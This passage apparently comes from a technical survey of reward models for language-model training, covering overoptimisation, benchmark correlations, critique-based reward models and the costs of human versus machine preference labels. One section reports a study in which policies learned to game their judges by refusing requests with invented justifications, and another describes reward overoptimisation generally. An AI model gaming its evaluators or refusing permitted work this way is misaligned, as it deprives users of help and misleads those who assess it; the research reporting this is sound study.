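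More labels helped in this experiment. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, the reward models barely improved on chance. Training on four times as many pairs gave clearly better results than going through the same pairs four times, which made no difference. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs are equally robust to overoptimisation, whatever their size or number of labels. That would be encouraging for critiques, which are meant to achieve the same accuracy with fewer labels. However, the held-out pairs contained answers from the policy itself, so they matched the reward model's actual use more closely than a public benchmark does.

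A penalty for moving too far from the starting policy is a common safeguard. In this experiment it worked no better than stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

Later researchers found the same pattern with other methods. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these algorithms' results, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A correction for length didn't remove the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies how the outcome depends on the amount of preference data as well as optimisation. The study used a gold model with 70 billion parameters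 and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and its formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation. A formula like this could give a more useful label equivalence, based on how many labels critiques save for a given quality of policy.

### Benchmark scores predict selection better than training

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of benchmark scores with later results. An 8-billion-parameter language model wrote 16 answers to each question from seven tests, including mathematics, programming and factual knowledge, and 113 reward models each chose the best answer. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The 113 models covered a wide range of scores, so the benchmark is probably a poorer guide to differences of two or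 three points, which is often all that critiques add.

Malik and colleagues then used 17 of the reward models to train policies with PPO. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The lowest-scoring reward models produced weaker policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies that did about equally well. These policies roughly matched a model trained directly on the same preference data, which averaged 60.3. The researchers reported the best checkpoint for each reward model, so their results don't show whether any policy got worse with further training.

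Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had started from a different line of language models than the policy, hardly improved it. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's recipe to their own models instead of downloading the finished one. They also cite a finding by Razin and colleagues that accuracy isn't enough if a reward model gives all of a policy's answers similar scores. It may rank the answers correctly, but the policy gets only a weak signal about which ones to write more often.

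Other studies found a weaker relationship or a negative one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after RLHF. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares how three benchmarks rank reward models with how the same models rank when used for best-of-N and PPO. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, two existing benchmarks reached 0.09 for best-of-N and between 0.03 and 0.14 for PPO. The study's own benchmark reached 0.26 and 0.37. These values all match multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the ranking covered only six reward models. If so, even 0.37 could easily be chance.

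A benchmark may also predict one property of a policy better than its overall quality. Liu and colleagues, who created RM-Bench, found that policies tended to rely less on style when their reward models were more accurate on Hard chat pairs. All four of these studies introduced a new benchmark, so the researchers had a reason to look for evidence in its favour. Unusually, Malik and colleagues report that their own benchmark predicts PPO results poorly.

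The same gain in accuracy from critiques can therefore improve the language model a lot or hardly at all. It is most likely to matter when the reward model is weak. Ye and colleagues used weak base models, but they tested the reward models only on fixed pairs and never used them to select answers or train a policy. Their claim that one pair with critiques is equivalent to 40 without them is therefore about benchmark accuracy.

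### CLoud as a judge of 16 answers

Ankner and colleagues tested whether CLoud, which writes a critique before scoring, selects better answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each of the 500 prompts in ArenaHard, a collection of demanding user requests. CLoud or a plain reward model chose one, and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct compared the chosen answer with one from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They repeated this with four sets of answers because the win rates varied a lot.

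| Comparison, in percentage points | 8B reward model | 70B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| CLoud's gain over the plain model in RewardBench accuracy | 4.65 | 5.84 |
| CLoud's gain over the plain model in best-of-16 win rate | 1.84 | 0.89 |
| Loss in win rate when CLoud trains on the teacher's critiques | 3.31 | 1.56 |

A gain of 1.84 points is about nine of the 500 prompts, and a gain of 0.89 points is four or five. The larger model had the larger gain in accuracy but the smaller gain in win rate, which is possible because the two measure different things. Sixteen answers from one model are also likely to be more alike than the pairs in RewardBench, so using a good reward model to choose among them makes less difference.

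CLoud did worse than the plain reward model, by about 1.5 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, when its scoring layer had trained on the teacher's critiques instead of its own. For the 70B model, this reverses the RewardBench result, where the version trained on the teacher's critiques kept about half of CLoud's lead over the plain model. A developer choosing between these two 70B models by RewardBench alone would have picked the one that selects worse answers. Averaging the scores from several critiques did not raise the win rate either.

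The model that judged these answers also wrote the critiques used to train CLoud, and it labelled the training pairs using ArenaHard's instructions for judges. Only CLoud was trained on those critiques, so some of its lead may reflect a closer match to that judge's preferences. People might not have preferred the same answers.

### EnGRICH in reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues trained policies against their reward models, which had learned from checklists based on human critiques. Each policy started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and trained for 100 steps on prompts from HelpSteer3. The reward models, built from Gemma3-12B, can only compare two answers at a time, so the researchers ranked the policy's eight answers to each prompt in a tournament where an answer dropped out after two losses. First place earned a reward of 1, last place earned 0, and the others were evenly spaced between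 them, so third place earned about 0.71.

The researchers evaluated the policies on three tests. IFEval uses programs to check whether an answer obeys exact instructions, such as a word limit. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 use a language model to compare answers with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length, and the Arena-Hard figures cover only creative writing. The column headings name the reward model used to train each policy.

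| Test | None (initial policy) | Verdict-only training | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 84.84 | 83.73 | 83.55 | 84.10 | 87.06 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 39.63 | 40.54 | 40.21 | 40.43 | 42.80 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 15.24 | 19.19 | 18.87 | 19.74 | 21.43 |

EnGRICH's policy scored 3.3 points higher on IFEval than the policy from verdict-only training, and about 2.3 points higher on each of the other tests. In creative writing, verdict-only training, which doesn't reward sound critiques, accounted for 4.0 of the 6.2 points that EnGRICH's policy gained over the initial one. On IFEval, the policies from the other three reward models were slightly worse than the initial policy. The test has only 541 prompts, so the drop after verdict-only training is about six prompts and could be chance. EnGRICH's lead of 18 prompts over verdict-only training is more convincing,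 but the researchers report a single result for each reward model and no margins of error.

Accuracy alone might not have predicted this lead. On RewardBench 2, the verdict-only reward model scored 55.6% and EnGRICH scored 59.9%. Both scores fall within the range where Malik and colleagues saw no difference between policies, although the two teams calculated their scores somewhat differently. If the lead is real, sound critiques may have helped in a way that accuracy doesn't measure, as Lai and colleagues argued based on their own policies. However, RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF also reward sound critiques, and their policies were no better overall than those from verdict-only training.

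Research on critics that help a model revise its answers has also found that an impressive critique isn't always useful. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained one set of critics on a language model's choices between pairs of critiques, and another on whether revised answers were better than the originals. GPT-4 preferred the revised answers 70.8% of the time when the critiques came from an untrained 7-billion-parameter critic, 72.3% when the critic was trained on preferred critiques, and 81.1% when it was trained on the results of revision. The experiment didn't train a policy, but it suggests that developers should judge critiques by their effect on answers where they can.

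### What happens in longer training?

A hundred steps may be too few for a policy to start exploiting a reward model's weaknesses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies at Meta for up to 1,200 steps. As in the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a strong model took the place of human judges. This gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges to reproduce its scores.

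Some of the smaller judges scored answers immediately. Others wrote out their reasoning first, much as a generative reward model writes a critique before its verdict. They learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and then, through reinforcement learning, to match its scores. After training, the two kinds of judge were much closer in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

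Training with judges that gave a mark without reasoning first led to ordinary overoptimisation, in which their own marks kept rising while the gold judge's marks fell. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high marks from the gold judge as well, even on new prompts. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was enough to train a policy that the gold judge rated highly, but a judge without reasoning was not, even with 14 billion.

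Liu and colleagues read the policies' answers and found that the policies had learned to refuse requests and give invented reasons why refusing was the right response. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though the researchers had added a rule against answers designed to win high marks. The same tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge for Arena-Hard v2. A policy built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above much stronger models.

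Experiments that use a gold model can detect overoptimisation only if the gold model gives bad answers low marks, and here it shared the smaller judges' error. The reasoning judges may even have learned the error from it. Judges that trained on the gold judge's marks without imitating its reasoning produced policies with lower gold marks, and longer reasoning led to higher ones. This is weaker evidence than it would normally be that written reasoning teaches a reward model more than labels do, because the higher marks may partly reflect the shared error.

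EnGRICH's gains probably don't come from refusals, since a policy that refused most requests could hardly have improved on IFEval, where a program checks the answers. But IFEval covers only exact instructions, and a language model judges the other two tests. Neither Li and colleagues nor Ankner and colleagues had people compare the final answers, so there is no direct evidence that people would prefer the ones produced with critiques. A developer who uses critiques to save on preference labels may therefore need to spend some of the savings on having people read the policy's answers during training.

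## Are critiques cheaper than the human labels they replace?

A developer pays for a dataset's preference labels once, but a reward model that takes critiques as input needs a new critique for every answer it scores. Critiques can therefore reduce the cost of labels, but they add a cost to every training run. At 2026 prices, the saving is large if one pair with critiques replaces 18 plain pairs, but it can disappear by the second run if one pair replaces only three. A language model that can critique two answers can also choose between them directly, which costs less than generating critiques.

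### The full account for one training run

In the *Synthetic Data & Distillation* chapter of his textbook, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs about $1 or more in 2026, sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a piece of feedback from a strong language model costs less than one cent. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and his example of a strong model, GPT-4o, dates from 2024. If a label costs $1 and a critique costs one cent, 100 critiques cost as much as one label.

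In the experiment by Ye and colleagues, 5,000 pairs with critiques from Command R+ matched about 90,000 pairs without critiques. The developer needs about 85,000 fewer human labels but 10,000 critiques for training, one for each answer. If the policy then trains on 100,000 prompts and writes eight answers to each, the critic must also critique 800,000 new answers. At 150 tokens each, a reasonable length for the short paragraph that Ye and colleagues requested, these critiques total 120 million tokens.

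| Item | When the developer pays | With critiques | Plain labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Once per dataset | $5,000 | $90,000 |
| Human-written critiques | Once per dataset | $0 | $0 |
| Critiques of the training answers | Once per dataset | $100 | $0 |
| Critiques of the policy's answers | Every run | $8,000 | $0 |
| Total for the first run | | $13,100 | $90,000 |

The second row is zero because Ye and colleagues' method uses only synthetic critiques. Li and colleagues describe the human critiques for EnGRICH as scarce and costly. If each critique raised the price of a label from $1 to $2, they would add $12,000.

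One cent per critique works out at $67 per million tokens written, but that price also has to cover the tokens the critic reads. An average conversation and answer in HelpSteer3 total about 1,000 tokens, so the critic would read 800 million tokens to write 120 million. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written, a critique would have cost about 3.9 cents and the whole run about $31,000, most of it for reading. The recurring cost has since fallen to roughly a quarter of that or less, while the cost of human labour, according to Lambert, has stayed about the same.

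### The break-even price of a label

Let *n* be the number of pairs with critiques, *k* the label equivalence, *S* the number of answers scored in each run, *r* the number of runs and *c* the price of a critique. Critiques pay for themselves if a human label costs more than

*c*(2*n* + *rS*) / (*n*(*k* − 1)).

The numerator is the total cost of the critiques, and the denominator is the number of labels saved. With the figures from the example, the break-even prices are:

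| Label equivalence | Labels saved | Break-even after one run | Break-even after ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 195,000 | $0.04 | $0.41 |
| 18 | 85,000 | $0.10 | $0.94 |
| 12 | 55,000 | $0.15 | $1.46 |
| 3 | 10,000 | $0.81 | $8.01 |

If labels cost $1 each and the equivalence is 18, critiques cost less than the labels they replace for up to ten training runs, but more from the eleventh. If the equivalence is 3, critiques for one run cost $8,100 and save $10,000 in labels, but a second run brings the cost to $16,100. Developers often train a policy several times to compare settings, so the cost could exceed the savings within a week. At $10 per label, an equivalence of 3 would still save money for up to 12 runs.

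The price of a critique matters just as much. If a smaller critic cost a tenth of a cent per critique, every break-even price in the table would fall by a factor of ten. But smaller critics tended to give a lower label equivalence in Ye and colleagues' tests, so a developer would have to measure both price and label equivalence.

The calculation assumes that the developer would otherwise have bought the extra labels. Few developers would pay $85,000 for labels that added 4.9 percentage points on RewardBench, when a preference-tuned starting model does better with the original 5,000 pairs. For a developer who would not have bought the extra labels, critiques add $8,100 to the bill for the same gain.

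### Delay, and labels that go out of date

Human labels also take time. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes a typical contract in which the vendor delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. The first weeks go mostly to calibration, and the developer can expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. Developers may have to reserve mathematics or programming annotators weeks in advance, and they can't easily postpone the work if their model isn't ready.

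A critic is much faster. If it writes 10,000 tokens a second across all its hardware, it finishes the 10,000 training critiques in two and a half minutes and the 800,000 critiques for a run in about three hours and twenty minutes, plus reading time. The time for the 800,000 critiques is spread over the run, because the policy can't learn from a batch of answers until the reward model has scored them.

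A developer who keeps improving a model also has to keep buying fresh labels. This could favour critiques, because each new round would need 5,000 labels instead of 90,000. Ye and colleagues didn't collect a second round, so we don't know whether 5,000 labels with critiques would still match 90,000 without them as the model's answers improve. Buying fewer labels would at least waste less money if they went unused. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never contributed to a final model.

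### Can a developer use critiques only in training?

The $8,000 per run goes to an outside critic. EnGRICH, CLoud and Critic-RM avoid this expense, but their reward models use computation to generate their own critiques when they score answers.

EnGRICH's reward model also has to generate text more often than an outside critic would. In its tournament, seven of the eight answers must lose twice, which takes at least 14 comparisons. For 100,000 prompts, that is at least 1.4 million written comparisons instead of 800,000 critiques. Each comparison should be cheaper than a critique, since the model has only 4 or 12 billion parameters and can run on the developer's own hardware. Li and colleagues used eight graphics processors for this stage and 32 for training.

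A plain scalar reward model generates no text, so it is even cheaper to run. Language models can help train one without adding to its running costs if they use their reasoning to produce the preference labels.

### Letting the language model choose

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this approach at Google in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Their method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), replaces the human annotator with a language model. The labelling model, PaLM 2 Large, first wrote a short explanation of which answer was better and why. The researchers then recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. They repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the results, because language models can favour an answer for its position.

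The explanation is in effect a critique, but the reward model trains only on the averaged probabilities, such as 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Even so, asking for reasons consistently brought the labels closer to human choices.

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on machine labels for the same pairs, then used each to train a policy. For the first two tasks in the table, the policy columns show how often human evaluators preferred the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's. For harmless dialogue, they show the share of answers the evaluators considered harmless.

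| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, machine labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, machine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on machine labels matched human preferences less often, yet their policies were about as good on two tasks and better on the third. When evaluators compared the two policies, they preferred the one trained with machine labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. After correction for length, these figures were 47% and 50%. The tests covered about 2,000 prompts in total, so they could have missed a small difference.

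A machine label cost about $0.06, compared with $0.67 for a human label. The human figure is an estimate based on a published price per word, and neither figure includes setting up the process or training annotators. At Lambert's 2026 prices, a human label costs at least a hundred times as much as a machine label. Labelling 90,000 pairs by machine would cost at most about $900, and training the policy would add no further labelling cost.

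Lee and colleagues also tested whether adding machine labels to existing human labels helps. For summaries, they trained a reward model on both. The policy trained with it beat the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The human dataset was already large, at about 93,000 pairs, so the machine labels may have had little to add.

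Lee and colleagues also tried dropping the reward model and having a language model mark each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training. The score was the average of the possible marks, weighted by the probability the model gave to each. For example, probabilities of 0.5 for a 7, 0.3 for an 8 and 0.2 for a 6 give a score of 7.1. Evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time to those from a policy trained with a reward model that had learned from the labels of a same-sized language model. This method needs no preference labels, but the developer has to pay for a judgement of every answer, as with critiques. The researchers used the smallest PaLM 2 model to keep the cost down.

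### Sending only the hard pairs to people

Developers can also combine human and model-generated labels. According to Lambert, later research favours sending difficult pairs to people and the rest to a language model, especially when the tests go beyond chat. According to Manning's summary of Lambert's chapter, people should also label the pairs where a mistake matters most.

It is difficult to tell which pairs are hard before anyone has labelled them. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, uses a reward model to find them. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and the reward model trains on those labels. Each pair's gap is the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o chose minus its score for the one GPT-4o rejected. A large positive gap means that the label fits the general pattern. A negative gap means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, even though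 it was trained on the opposite label.

If the gaps level off at about +2, the method trusts the labels on pairs above +2. Below −2, it assumes that GPT-4o was wrong and reverses the label without human review. People start labelling at −2 and work upwards. The next reward model trains on their labels and the more trustworthy machine labels. Each human label is repeated four times so that the machine labels don't outweigh them. The researchers leave out part of the uncertain middle at first and restore most of it in later rounds.

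The researchers ran the process on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled 6% of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (about 9,700 pairs) and 7% of the summaries dataset (about 6,500). For a comparison at equal human effort, the researchers had people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the trained policy's answer over the starting policy's.

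| Labels used to train the policy | HH-RLHF | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with random pairs labelled by people | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with hard pairs labelled by people | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Choosing hard pairs instead of random ones gained 5.6 points on HH-RLHF and 2.5 on summaries. With about 4,000 test prompts, the sampling error on each figure is about 0.8 points. The human labels were essential. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, the reward model reached 87.7% accuracy with the full method but only 75.7%, almost where it began, after five rounds without human labels. How the researchers used the labels mattered just as much, because accuracy reached only 75.8% when they neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful machine ones.

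However, 25% of the "human" labels for HH-RLHF and 20% of those for the summaries were the opposite of what people had chosen. Xu and colleagues first trained a reward model on all the original labels, reversed the ones it disagreed with, and treated the result as the truth in every experiment. The revised labels did produce better policies than the originals (55.7% against 51.0% on HH-RLHF), so many of the reversals were probably corrections. But labels revised to agree with one reward model are easier for another to learn. The revision also required every human label in the dataset, so a developer who buys only 6% of them can't repeat it.

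Real annotators would mislabel some of the pairs this method sends them, and each mistake would count four times. The researchers acknowledge that such errors can spread through later rounds. They expect annotators to be more careful when they have fewer pairs to judge, but they didn't test this. The 6 to 7% figure is therefore best read as what the method could achieve with unusually clean labels.

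A rough comparison for 90,000 pairs, at $1 for a human label and one cent for anything a language model produces, looks like this:

| Method | Human labels | Cost of the first run | Cost of each later run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 90,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Human labels with critiques, equivalence of 18 | 5,000 | $13,100 | $8,000 |
| Machine labels, with people relabelling 6% | 5,400 | $6,300 | $0 |
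| Machine labels only | 0 | $900 | $0 |

These figures leave out the computation that all four methods need to train and run the reward model. Routing also requires training several reward models in turn and waiting for annotators between rounds, so Xu and colleagues suggest splitting the human work into only about two batches. The second and third methods use nearly the same amount of human work, but nobody appears to have compared their accuracy on the same data. Until someone does, routing's lower price is a good reason to try it first.

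*REAL* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach and has people label pairs whose answers clearly differ. On HH-RLHF and a collection of forum answers, this reduced labelling errors and saved up to 65% of the annotators' work. The two findings are compatible. If people supply all the labels, a close pair costs as much to label as a clear one but is less useful for training. People add more by judging the pairs a language model got wrong if it has already labelled the clear ones.

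### Skywork-Reward-V2: careful labels at scale

The strongest case for combining people and language models comes from Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of scalar reward models that neither take in nor generate critiques. In tests by Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, a 70-billion-parameter model. It scored 92.8% on RM-Bench, where the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 built from Qwen-2.5-Instruct reached 79.1%. The models differ in too many ways to show that critiques are unnecessary, but good labels can evidently produce a very good reward model without them.

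In the first phase, people labelled a small set of pairs and language models labelled a larger one. The researchers trained a reward model on the machine labels and tested it on the human ones. Where it made a mistake or was unsure, they looked for similar unlabelled pairs, up to eight for each mistake and fewer where the model was more confident. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. The researchers ran this process for eight rounds, using each human label both to test the reward model and to guide many machine labels.

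Liu and colleagues measured what each kind of labelling added during the first round. Filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while filtering them with human judgement raised it by 2.3 points. Adding human examples to the language models' instructions improved on the language models alone by 0.9 points, so part of the benefit of human judgement carried over to pairs that no person had seen.

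Different setups may explain why Lee and colleagues, unlike Liu and colleagues, found that machine labels did as well as human ones. Lee and colleagues started from small, weak policies and tested three fairly simple tasks. Liu and colleagues were trying to improve a reward model that was already good, using pairs that mostly had machine labels to begin with, so more labels of the same kind may have added little.

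The quality of the human work also made a large difference. The same annotators labelled three comparable sets of pairs, with a different amount of help for each, and the researchers added each set to the same starting data.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and both answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, with machine-written notes on the task | 72.1 | 1.1 |
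| The same, with search engines, language models and detailed rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The notes described what the user wanted and how to judge that particular pair. They aren't critiques, because they don't assess the answers, but they show another way to use generated text in training without having to generate it at scoring time. The gain of 0.4 is weak evidence, since the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the new labels, but the gain of 3.2 is much larger than that difference. Annotators who have to search for facts and run code presumably take longer over each pair, so these labels probably cost well over $1 each, but one careful label may still be better value than several quick ones.

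### What people still add

Human and machine labels go wrong in different ways. Suppose that each annotator is wrong on 20% of pairs, independently of the others, and that a language model is wrong on a fixed 15%. One human label is then less reliable than one machine label. But the majority of three annotators is wrong only

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

of the time, while the language model is still wrong on the same 15% however often the developer asks it. Lee and colleagues found that repetition could even do harm. When they averaged the labelling model's choices over 16 different explanations, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%.

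A language model may repeatedly favor its own writing, and another model from the same family is unlikely to reveal this error. A developer needs a small number of human labels as an independent check. At the lower price, 1,000 labels cost about $1,000, and the sampling error on an accuracy of 80% is about 1.3 points. Xu and colleagues include such a check in their method. Users review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those the language model should find easy, and low agreement means the instructions need changing.

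People are also hard to replace where the language model lacks the necessary information. Lambert thinks most developers can use a leading general model as a judge unless the task involves private information that isn't on the public internet. Companies that adapt a model to their own documents have this problem. Xu and colleagues point out that privacy rules may allow only the company's own experts to see all the data, which makes it difficult for an outside team to write good instructions for a labelling model. Expert labels cost more than average, so reducing the number of human labels would also save the most money in these cases.

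Lambert writes that the balance between human and machine preference data in the latest models is unknown, although the industry often regards human data as a major competitive advantage. Nvidia, which is more open than most laboratories, has used a mixture of human preferences and language-model feedback for several recent models, including Nemotron Nano 3. Lambert advises newcomers to try machine feedback first, and he expects larger projects to add human data eventually.
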